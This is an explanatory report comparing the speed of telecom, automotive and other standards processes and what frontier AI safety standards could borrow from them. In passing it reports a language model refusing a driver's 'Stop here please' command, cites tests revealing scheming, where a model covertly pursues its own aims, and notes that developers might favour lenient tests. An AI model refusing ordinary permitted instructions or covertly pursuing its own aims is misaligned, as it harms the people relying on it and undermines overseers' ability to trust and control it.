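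The last step, usually three months after the stage 3 freeze, is to freeze the machine-readable code that phones and network equipment use to format their messages. Corrections then continue for at least two years. According to What the Spec's *Release planning*, a guide to the June 2026 system plenary, the meeting received 487 change requests for Release 20, which was still open, 143 for Release 19, 36 for Release 18 and seven for Release 17.

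Engineers who find a serious error while working on a new release must also correct it in every earlier release that 3GPP has not closed for good. New features, however, can go only into a release that is still open, because companies have already built equipment to the frozen ones.

3GPP's working methods, reproduced in What the Spec's *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0*, favour keeping the date and moving a late feature to the next release. The working group can instead ask for an extension, generally of no more than two quarterly meetings. Postponing a feature may also mean deleting its half-finished parts from the specifications, according to What the Spec's *What a Release is, and what freezing one costs*. If so many features are late that the release would contain little new, 3GPP can delay the whole freeze.

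### How well has 3GPP kept to its dates?

| Release | Stage 3 freeze | End date | Months since previous freeze | Changes to the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (first 5G) | Mar 2019 | Jun 2019 | – | part delivered early, in Dec 2017 |
| 16 | Jul 2020 | Jul 2020 | 16 | |
| 17 | Mar 2022 | Jun 2022 | 20 | first expected in 2021, delayed by the pandemic |
| 18 | Mar 2024 | Jun 2024 | 24 | freeze first set for Dec 2023 |
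| 19 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2025 | 18 | |
| 20 | Mar 2027 (planned) | Jun 2027 (planned) | 18 | |
| 21 (first 6G) | Dec 2028 (planned) | Mar 2029 (planned) | 21 | |

The four completed intervals average 19.5 months. 3GPP's working methods still call for "approximately annual" releases, but even the shortest interval was 16 months.

Release 15 came out in parts because some companies wanted to launch 5G quickly. In December 2017, 3GPP finished the specifications for adding 5G radio to an existing 4G network, 15 months before the full release froze. This let operators start sooner, but the equipment maker Ericsson now calls the approach a mistake. Its *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* says that relying on the 4G core held back more advanced features that need a 5G core. 3GPP is designing 6G to work without the older network from the start.

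Postponing features to a later release works when only a few are late, but it helps less when everything is late for the same reason, as happened with Release 17. 3GPP had approved the release's contents in December 2019, just before the pandemic stopped its physical meetings. Remote meetings were slower, and the busiest groups could receive more than 1,000 e-mails in a day. In December 2020, 3GPP's *Release 17 timeline agreed* announced a later freeze but left the list of features unchanged, the opposite of 3GPP's usual rule of keeping the date and postponing features.

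### Frequent releases, slow features

3GPP can publish often because it works on several releases at once. In June 2026 it was planning Release 21, writing Release 20, finishing Release 19 and correcting Releases 17 and 18.

Individual features take much longer than releases. 3GPP began studying satellite links for 5G in 2017, during Release 15. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in minutes, so the phone has to handle a signal whose delay and frequency keep changing. The first study covered possible uses and signal behavior. A second, during Release 16, compared technical solutions and ended in December 2019. 3GPP then added satellite links to Release 17, whose protocols froze in March 2022. Writing the specifications took 27 months, but the whole process lasted about five years and spanned three releases.

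A new generation of networks takes longer still. The first 6G release is due to finish almost ten years after the first 5G release did. 3GPP approved its first study of 6G radio in December 2024, with support from 56 companies, according to Converge Digest's *3GPP Approves 6G Study Item, Advancing Global Standardization Efforts*. The chip designer Qualcomm (2026) reports that formal work on the radio specifications is due to run from March 2027 to March 2029.

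The 6G radio specifications will therefore take 24 months from the approval of the formal project, or 51 months from the first study. SC 42's median of 40 to 44 months also excludes preliminary work, so it is comparable with the 24-month figure. By that measure 3GPP is much faster, even though a radio generation is a far larger job than one AI standard. But a regulator waiting for a standard to cover a new subject would also have to wait for the studies.

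### Where 6G stands

By June 2026, 3GPP had finished the study of 6G requirements and made several basic technical choices. For example, it agreed on the main waveforms and decided to reuse most of 5G's methods for protecting data against transmission errors.

3GPP has not decided how operators will move from 5G to 6G. Operators had wanted an answer for more than a year before the June plenary, where the radio chair said that "no decisions were possible". In September, 3GPP again failed to agree and postponed the decision to the plenary that opens in Boston on 7 December. Muñoz (2026) reports in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo* that European manufacturers and Huawei are on opposing sides, but that the industry still expects commercial 6G around 2030.

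3GPP can't postpone this decision to a later release as easily as it could a satellite feature, because companies need to know which combinations of 5G and 6G their hardware must support before they design it. Vodafone warned in June that a good decision in September would require some hardware decisions straight away. A vote may not settle the matter, because neither side can win if each has at least 30% of the votes.

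The place of AI in the 6G core is also undecided. Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, describes three options: building AI into the network's existing functions, giving it a separate domain, or designing the core around agents. So far, 3GPP has kept its 2029 date despite these disputes, but each postponed decision leaves less time to write the specifications that depend on it.

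### Why do companies finish on time?

3GPP probably keeps to its schedule mainly because companies lose sales until they agree on a shared interface, as is usual with compatibility standards. This affects phone makers, chip designers and operators, because a phone has to work with masts from several manufacturers and on networks all over the world.

Industry also implements the specifications "almost in parallel with the writing of them", according to ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022). Engineers can therefore find mistakes early, and companies that have already spent money on a design have a strong interest in keeping to the schedule.

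Patents are another incentive. A company can charge royalties on equipment that uses a standard if the standard can't work without the company's patented invention. 3GPP's partner bodies ask owners to license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Royalties help pay for research and delegates, but they also give companies more to fight over, which lengthens delays in Simcoe's model of standards committees.

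Large companies employ people whose main job is standards, and few volunteers with another full-time job could keep up with 1,000 e-mails a day. Jain, who chairs the system plenary, is a senior director of standards at Intel, and Chen, who chaired the radio plenary until 2025, heads cellular standards at Apple (Jain and Chen, 2026, *3GPP Release 20*).

Engineers can also settle some arguments by testing whether a phone connects, how far a signal reaches and how much data gets through. Tests make weak proposals easier to reject, but they may not settle a dispute between two designs that both work.

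The timetable may reduce conflict. A company that fails to get a feature into one release can try again about 18 months later, so it loses less by giving way than it would if the next chance were ten years away. The 6G migration dispute fits this explanation, because the choice will affect equipment for years.

It is hard to tell how much each of these causes contributes. Internet engineers also write compatibility standards and can test them, yet their documents have taken steadily longer to finish. They have no fixed releases, which suggests that 3GPP's timetable helps. But their times are measured from a document's first draft, and 3GPP's advantage shrinks or disappears if the time spent on its studies is included.

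### What the system costs

A standards body can keep to a date by accepting several options instead of choosing between them, but each option can add equipment combinations that operators have to test, update and support for years. NGMN, an alliance led by mobile operators, has asked 3GPP to settle on one main route from 5G to 6G, in which both share the same spectrum. TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) reports that NGMN wants supporters of any extra route to show that it meets a need the main one can't, and that the benefit justifies the complexity.

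This request also reflects an imbalance between companies. Operators pay for the networks, but 3GPP's work depends on detailed technical proposals, and TeleSemana argues that companies with large research departments are better placed to write them. 3GPP limits how many leaders of a working group can come from the same part of its membership, such as the Chinese or European body. That may prevent one region from dominating the leadership, but it doesn't help a small company that can't afford a research team.

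Patents cause disputes long after a release is finished. ETSI publishes the patents that companies declare as possibly essential but doesn't check whether the standard needs them. Companies therefore argue, sometimes in court, over which patents are essential and what they are worth. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court confirmed in a case between the patent holder Unwired Planet and Huawei that an English court could set the terms of a worldwide licence.

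### Which parts could AI safety copy?

An AI standards body could easily copy 3GPP's timetable by publishing a new set of tests every 18 months, starting the next set before finishing the current one, and meeting quarterly. Developers could try draft tests on their models while the experts were still writing them, which would expose unclear instructions and tests that were already too easy.

This would still leave a long wait for new subjects. Suppose the body approved a list of tests every 19.5 months, 3GPP's average interval, and took 27 months to write them, as 3GPP did with Release 17. Tests for a new kind of model would then take about 37 months on average, with ten months until the next list and 27 to write them. That is ten months less than the 47 months between ChatGPT's release and the target date for SC 42's generative AI definitions.

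Freezes would give developers a stable target, and correcting old releases, as 3GPP does, would also help. But the body would need to define errors more broadly than 3GPP does. A test can stop working because models have learned to recognise it, even if the text of the standard is correct. Under 3GPP's rules, replacing such a test would probably count as new functionality and have to wait for the next release.

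Postponing unfinished work is riskier for AI safety standards than for phone standards. When 3GPP postpones a feature, phones only lack that feature for another year or two. The safety tests that are hardest to write are the most likely to be late, and they may cover the most dangerous abilities. A release of the standard could come out on time with a good test for chatbots and none for agents. The standards body could reduce false reassurance by listing the risks each release doesn't cover.

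An AI standards body could also easily copy 3GPP's 71% voting threshold, but the result would depend on who could vote. In 3GPP, both buyers and sellers of equipment have votes, so each can resist proposals that mainly benefit the other. If AI developers held 71% of the votes on a safety standard, they could pass a lenient test on their own. Governments, independent testers and business customers would together need about 30% of the votes to block it.

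Direct funding could replace some of the incentive that patents provide in 3GPP. A safety test is unlikely to earn much in royalties, so governments or a levy on AI developers might have to pay for full-time experts. However, funding wouldn't make safety as easy to measure as a radio signal.

The commercial need for a shared interface is the hardest part of 3GPP's approach to reproduce for AI, because developers can sell their models without a common safety test. Lawmakers could create a similar need by banning the sale of any frontier model that hasn't passed a standard test. Developers would then want the test finished quickly, but they would also want a test their models could pass.

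## Have road-vehicle safety standards kept up with machine learning?

Neural networks were helping to steer production cars by October 2015. ISO published its first document devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles in December 2024, about nine years later. In the meantime, committees kept adding standards on related problems, which gave carmakers some guidance. The AI document leaves much of the technical detail to each manufacturer, and some researchers doubt it suits the newest driving models.

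Cars are a useful comparison for frontier AI because the car industry has unusually good conditions for writing safety standards. Carmakers have employed safety engineers for decades, and many countries check new car models before they go on sale. A company that ignores an accepted standard may struggle to defend itself in court after a crash.

### Failing without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, came out in November 2011. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, for instance because of a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011) excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing has gone wrong, from its scope.

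Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure) and how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm (controllability). Together the ratings give a level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. Low-risk combinations get the label QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

A learned perception system can cause an accident even when every component works as designed and the code has no errors. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on recognising pedestrian crossings, gives the example of a detector that misses someone on a skateboard because the rider moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

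ISO revised the standard in December 2018, when neural networks were already in cars. According to ISO, the main changes included requirements for trucks and buses and references to cybersecurity. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks. According to DIN, work on the third edition began in October 2024, and ISO still listed it as a working draft in March 2026.

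### One standard on top of another

Committees left ISO 26262 in place and wrote further documents to cover what it omits.

| Document | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nov 2011, revised Dec 2018 | faults in vehicle electronics |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | Jan 2019 | hazards without a fault (provisional) |
| UL 4600 | 2020, with later editions | safety cases for autonomous products |
| ISO 21448 | Jun 2022 | hazards without a fault (full standard) |
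| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Jan 2024 | AI and functional safety in any industry |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dec 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Apr 2025 | automated driving systems |

The skateboard problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform too poorly or have incomplete specifications. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a 54-page Publicly Available Specification, one of ISO's quicker document types. ISO published the 181-page full standard 41 months later, and carmakers could use the provisional text in the meantime.

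*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same hazard differently. In one example, a car lets its driver take both hands off the wheel only on motorways, but its perception system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets only a QM (quality management) rating, partly because the driver is still responsible for the car. ISO 21448 requires engineers to assess the remaining risk, because the mistake could cause an injury that the driver might not be able to prevent.

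UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the standard non-prescriptive because it leaves the choice of design to the manufacturer. UL 4600 directly addresses neural networks, including their vulnerability to inputs altered to fool them.

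SC 42's Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing safety standards fit them. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of it for vehicles.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) says in its introduction that it could not give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology is changing so fast. Instead, it sets out a process by which each manufacturer builds its own safety argument.

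The manufacturer first analyses hazards for the whole vehicle under the older standards. The main steps for the AI system follow, with any examples Abbaspour and colleagues give from their motorway detector.

1. **Plan the work (clause 7).** The manufacturer sets up a safety process that runs from design to use on the road.
2. **Build the argument (clause 8).** It sets out why the AI system is safe enough and what evidence would support that.
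3. **Derive requirements for the AI (clause 9).** The detector must classify roads correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds.
4. **Choose a design (clause 10).** The detector combines GPS, camera and radar, so that it doesn't depend on a single sensor.
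5. **Manage the data (clause 11).** Each safety requirement needs matching requirements for the data. In another example, from *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reviewers check whether 10,000 labelled images represent the intended driving conditions well enough, and engineers add simulated scenes with hazardous shadows.
6. **Test the system (clause 12).** Engineers test the AI component alone and then as part of the larger system.
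7. **Analyse errors (clause 13).** They look for the causes of unsafe outputs and ways to reduce them.
8. **Monitor it on the road (clause 14).** If the manufacturer retrains the AI, it must approve the new version before release.
9. **Check the tools (clause 15).** The manufacturer needs grounds for trusting the software it used to develop the model.

The numbers in step 3 are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on choices ISO leaves to the manufacturer. The detector calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, and the other limit allows one.

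Abbaspour and colleagues also suggest a whole-system target of at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, the driver and the car's other safeguards would have to prevent harm in 999 of every 1,000 cases.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that they haven't done so for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

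Proving that a system meets a safety target, such as fewer than one hazardous event per million kilometres, takes a lot of driving. If events occur at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). At one event per million kilometres, that chance falls to 5% after about 3 million kilometres. A hundred test cars each driving 500 kilometres a day would need about 60 days without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month couldn't finish this test before the next version was ready. Simulation can replace some of the driving if engineers can show that it is realistic enough.

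*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that tests should concentrate on pedestrians close to the car. A detector that does well on average, even in a long test, could still miss too many of them.

### Nine years, or six months early?

The lag depends on which use of machine learning it is measured from. Tesla released its Autopilot driver assistance in October 2015, with a Mobileye chip that used neural networks to interpret camera images. Thousands of ordinary drivers could use Autopilot, so this is a reasonable date for the first wide deployment. For cars without a driver, the table starts in October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public.

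| Start | Document | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, Oct 2015 | ISO/PAS 21448, Jan 2019 | 39 months |
| Driver assistance, Oct 2015 | ISO/PAS 8800, Dec 2024 | 110 months |
| Driverless taxis, Oct 2020 | UL 4600, Apr 2020 | 6 months early |
| Driverless taxis, Oct 2020 | ISO/TS 5083, Apr 2025 | 54 months |

The 110-month lag is measured to the first document dedicated to AI. The lag would still be six years if measured from December 2018, when the second edition of ISO 26262 came out and could have covered machine learning.

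Slow drafting explains only part of the delay. ISO (2021) described the project to a UN working party in September 2021, when the experts were already at work, so they took at least 39 months to write the document. Up to 71 months had passed before they began. An earlier start would probably have saved more time than a faster procedure, though experts in 2016 would have known less about what to write.

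Choosing a quicker document type didn't save much time either. The 39 months are close to SC 42's median of 40 to 44 months for a full International Standard. The approval ballot took only eight weeks, from 21 August to 16 October 2024.

Publishing a standard also has little immediate effect on cars already on the road. ISO 26262 exempted systems that were in production or under development when it came out, and ISO's specification TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), does the same. It therefore does not cover driverless taxis that were already operating in April 2025.

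The industry's habit of publishing a provisional text and then improving it still has clear advantages. More than three years before the full standard, carmakers had provisional guidance on failures that occur without a fault. ISO is now revising ISO/PAS 8800, its provisional document on AI, in a similar way. On 7 October 2026 it registered two full International Standards to follow it, one on definitions and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Under the new deadlines, they could take until about March 2030. A 12-month extension could delay them until after ISO/PAS 8800 lapses in December 2030.

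In June 2026 ISO began two more reports. DIN lists one as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and the other covers methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety. They address some of the details that the 2024 document left open.

### When one network does the driving

In an older design, one program might find pedestrians, another predict where they will walk, and a third plan the car's path. Engineers can write a requirement for each program and test each program separately. An end-to-end model is a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Tesla began releasing such a system to customers in early 2024, before ISO had published its AI document.

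An end-to-end model may have no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers can't simply require the detector to find 99% of pedestrians. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) argues that the best-performing end-to-end models are the hardest to fit to standards that rely on listing possible failures in advance. It applies this criticism to ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 as well as the older standards. As a partial remedy, it proposes mathematical proofs that steering errors will stay within set limits in conditions nobody has tested.

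Manufacturers can still use ISO/PAS 8800. Its scope includes any kind of AI, so they could treat the whole network as one component and base their safety argument on how the car drives. A separate monitor, such as the one in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), could check the network's behaviour and switch the car to a safe state. But evidence about the whole car is much harder to collect than evidence about one detector, and ISO says the document doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

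Language models raise further problems because they can respond slowly or refuse instructions. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, software that uses a language model to turn a driver's speech into vehicle commands. They gave four models 30 spoken instructions each. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average to produce a command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's slowest response took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help.

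The test used a laptop microphone and did not take place in a moving car, and 30 commands are too few to show how often such failures would happen. Newer models may also respond faster. But ISO/PAS 8800 barely covers failures like the refusal. Feakins and colleagues found that it has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and the system's intended purpose.

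They also point out that a carmaker buying a general-purpose model has little control over how the AI company trained it. The carmaker can test the finished model and monitor it in the car, but it can't trace the training data back to its own safety requirements, as step 5 expects. This could become a common problem if carmakers build frontier models into their vehicles.

### The UN wrote its own rules

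On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. It voted twice because the rules fall under two treaties with different members. The first, from 1958, allows vehicles approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, whose members put the rules into their own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

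The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles after sale, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The safety case is also the central idea of UL 4600. UNECE's summary names no ISO standard, though a manufacturer could presumably use work done under ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence. The rules don't set a single performance threshold that every vehicle must meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

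Once governments started drafting, they weren't obviously slower than ISO. The UN working party adopted its draft in January 2026 after two years of intensive work, although Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes a decade of preparation. If the rules take effect as planned, they will do so 75 months after Waymo opened its service.

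François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party, said in The Star's *UN* (2024) that settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances such as electric cars. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities when he said this. His claim is fair if "first" means before the mass sale of driverless cars, which has taken much longer than companies once predicted.

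The broad requirements of the UN rules should still apply when carmakers switch from separate programs to end-to-end models. Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules technology neutral. But authorities must still decide what evidence is good enough. China has written a more detailed national standard, which was awaiting approval in June, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The UN working party is preparing separate guidance on evidence, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a revised draft for September, three months after governments adopted the rules.

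## Can quicker routes than full consensus serve frontier AI?

Several routes are quicker than full consensus, mostly because fewer people have to agree. They work well for software that connects AI systems, since users soon find out whether the software works. They are riskier for safety tests, because the companies that write a test may also have to pass it.

The table compares five routes. None of these documents is legally binding in itself.

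| Route | Who writes the text | Time taken | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft on AI documentation | a US government agency | 16 months from launch of the pilot to first public draft | other countries, until it reaches SC 42 |
| Frontier Model Forum | member companies | 12 months from founding to first advice on safety evaluations | governments and non-members |
| UK best practice | a government institute, with developers and others | plan announced in October 2026 | anyone who would have a vote in a standards body |
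| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic at first, later a wider group of engineers | four versions in 13 months | people whom agents affect but who don't build them |
| SPDX, adopted by ISO and IEC | an open-source software project | at most 15 months from the project's text to an International Standard | national bodies, which vote on a finished text |

### Giving the committee a draft

A zero draft is a nearly complete text that a standards committee receives at the start, so that it doesn't have to write its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, is trying this approach for AI standards. NIST says people repeatedly told it that these standards were urgent and that writing them required a wider range of experts than usual. Meeting both demands at once is difficult, so NIST gathers comments first and writes the draft itself.

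NIST introduced the idea of Zero Drafts at a symposium in September 2024, as CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project* reports, and launched the pilot in March 2025. From four possible topics, it chose testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets. NIST published the documentation outline on 12 September 2025 and took comments until 17 October (NIST, 2025). In March 2026 staff were still turning the outlines into text, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). The first public draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), followed in July.

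By then the document had not yet entered a standards body. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST planned at least one more revision before sending the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI must then decide to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 must accept the proposal.

Suppose the United States proposes the text in January 2027 and SC 42 needs no drafting time. With the default consultations and six weeks for publication, the standard would appear in early November 2027, 32 months after the pilot began. A committee that had opened its own proposal ballot in March 2025 and worked at SC 42's median speed would need 43 to 47 months, so the zero draft would save 11 to 15 months at best. The official latency would be only about seven months because it excludes the time NIST spent on the draft.

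This route will save less time if other countries want to rewrite the text. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" in SC 42. Their draft also takes its definition of "AI model" from SC 42's terminology standard "or amendments to it". The amendment containing that definition was still unpublished in June 2026, so a text written outside the committee still depends on the committee's other work.

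The draft covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems, for which NIST considers documentation practice less mature. It excludes even the filters that check a model's output. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This objection matters most for agents, because what an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and permissions.

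NIST published an outline of its zero draft on testing in July 2025 (NIST, 2025) but had not released the full draft a year later. The draft will offer a general framework and won't focus on specific test methods, so a frontier developer could follow both zero drafts and still not know which tests to run.

### Adopting a finished document

ISO and IEC quickly adopted SPDX, an externally developed format for listing the components of a piece of software and their licences. The project behind SPDX released version 2.2 in May 2020. ISO and IEC published a slightly revised version, 2.2.1, as ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021, using their joint committee's older route for outside specifications.

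That took at most 15 months, more than two years less than SC 42's median of 40 to 44 months. But the project had published its first version in 2011, so the text had already been in use for a decade, which would not be true of a new safety test.

The adopted text also fell behind its source. In April 2024 the SPDX project released version 3.0, which added ways to describe AI models and datasets. The International Standard was then 32 months old and still contained version 2.2.1. Adoption had saved the committee from writing the first edition, but each later version would need another adoption. Companies could already use the AI additions, but a law that cited the ISO number would not cover them.

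### Protocols that spread through use

Developers of AI agents have often not waited for a standards body. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

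Two of Anthropic's main rivals had adopted the protocol within five months, and it had a neutral owner after just over a year. Its existing maintainers continued to make the technical decisions after the change of owner. Google transferred its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other, even faster, releasing it in April 2025 and moving it to the Linux Foundation in June.

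The first four versions of the Model Context Protocol are dated 5 November 2024 and 26 March, 18 June and 25 November 2025, an average of just over four months apart. The March version let programs send several requests in one batch, and the June version removed this feature 12 weeks later, which is as long as a single enquiry vote in ISO.

Quick revision reduces the harm from mistakes, but only if somebody notices them. The first version had no common way to check whether a user was authorised to use a remote server, and the March version added one. Developers find out immediately if two programs fail to connect, but a security weakness may stay hidden until an attack, and the victim may have had no part in choosing the protocol.

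### Company groups and government institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety practices together. A year later it published early advice on evaluating frontier models. Its members can move quickly because there are few of them and they face similar technical problems. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that companies risk breaking competition law if they share safety information directly, so they may need an intermediary.

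Companies also write their own safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. That gave them nine months, less time than SC 42 typically takes to move a standard from enquiry draft to publication.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the criticism of these frameworks. One problem is vague wording, so that observers could reasonably disagree about, for example, what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The frameworks also differ too much for outsiders to compare companies.

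Companies' own frameworks also go out of date. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest model. By the time Pistillo wrote, about a year later, tests of newer models had drawn attention to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and the framework didn't cover it. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to update the framework, but it issued the revised version in April 2025, 16 months after the first.

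Government institutes offer a route that is more independent of the companies. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not seek to impose requirements. A NIST centre is doing similar work in the United States. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

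AI institutes can publish without a ballot, but agreement among several of them still takes time. The international network of AI institutes first met in November 2024 and finished its first best-practice document 20 months later, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has ten members, including the EU but not China.

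The UK institute also relies on companies to let it test their models. It has no legal power to demand access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons committee listed this among the gaps in British law, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Because the institute depends on companies' goodwill, it may find it hard to recommend a test that its most important partners oppose.

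Best practice also carries less weight in trade law than a consensus standard. A product rule based on an institute's advice doesn't get the WTO's presumption in favour of rules that follow international standards.

### Companies marking their own work

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026) that AI companies increasingly set the standards by which others judge their systems. Laws require AI to be accurate, fair or robust but leave the details to standards that often don't exist yet. Companies must still document how they comply. If a dispute reaches court, a company's documentation may be the only detailed account of what compliance involves, so it starts to define what the law requires.

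Cofone gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud. If no standard limits false accusations, the agency or its supplier decides how many are acceptable. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Cofone argues that a published limit on errors could have forced a correction sooner, but that none existed.

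US employment law shows that an outside benchmark can be useful but become outdated. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer is expected to justify the test. Regulators wrote the guidelines for pencil-and-paper tests, and Cofone says they have written no equivalent for AI hiring tools.

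He blames the pacing problem on lawmakers, who delegated the substance of the law to specifications that nobody then supplied. The usual account blames the speed of the technology. He judges a rule by whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. He wants technical and legal staff to draft rules together, and research funders to support concepts that both groups can use, but neither step would produce a standard quickly.

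This criticism applies most clearly to companies working alone. A Frontier Model Forum document is at least public and shared by several developers, so outsiders can compare a company with its rivals. But if every member prefers a lenient test, their agreement offers little protection.

The main reply is that the companies know their systems best. Ball lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, such as making a model resistant to manipulation and watching for illicit requests. He also doubts that traditional standards bodies can adapt quickly enough. But he proposes private certifying bodies that the government would authorise and oversee, rather than letting developers judge themselves. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

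Several certifiers would compete, which could encourage better methods or lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's safeguards against that choice depend on a government that can recognise a weak certifier.

The knowledge argument is strongest for deciding how to run a test and weakest for deciding how much risk to accept. An engineer who trained a model may know best how to bring out a dangerous ability in it, but that doesn't entitle her employer to decide how much danger the public should tolerate. Outsiders can also gain some of this knowledge. The UK institute has three years of experience testing frontier models and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, though only because companies gave it access.

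### Private draft first, consensus later

Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes combining the two approaches. He wants a common list of "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model must have before it can do something very dangerous. To carry out a cyberattack alone, for instance, a model might need to find a software flaw and then write a program that exploits it. Developers would agree on a preliminary list through the Frontier Model Forum. A body such as ISO, IEC or CEN-CENELEC would then turn it into a consensus standard, which company policies and laws could cite.

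The first stage would give testers a list to use while the committee worked, and would test that list on real models, much as phone makers test 3GPP's drafts. The handover would be difficult because the 22-week ISO and IEC route works only for a text that needs no immediate changes. Governments and consumer groups that had no part in the first stage would have to accept the companies' list as it stood or take longer to improve it.

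Bringing some of them into the first stage would reduce this problem but slow the process somewhat. An expiry date on the private draft would also help, because the companies would lose their preferred text if they dragged out the second stage.

### Could insurers demand better standards?

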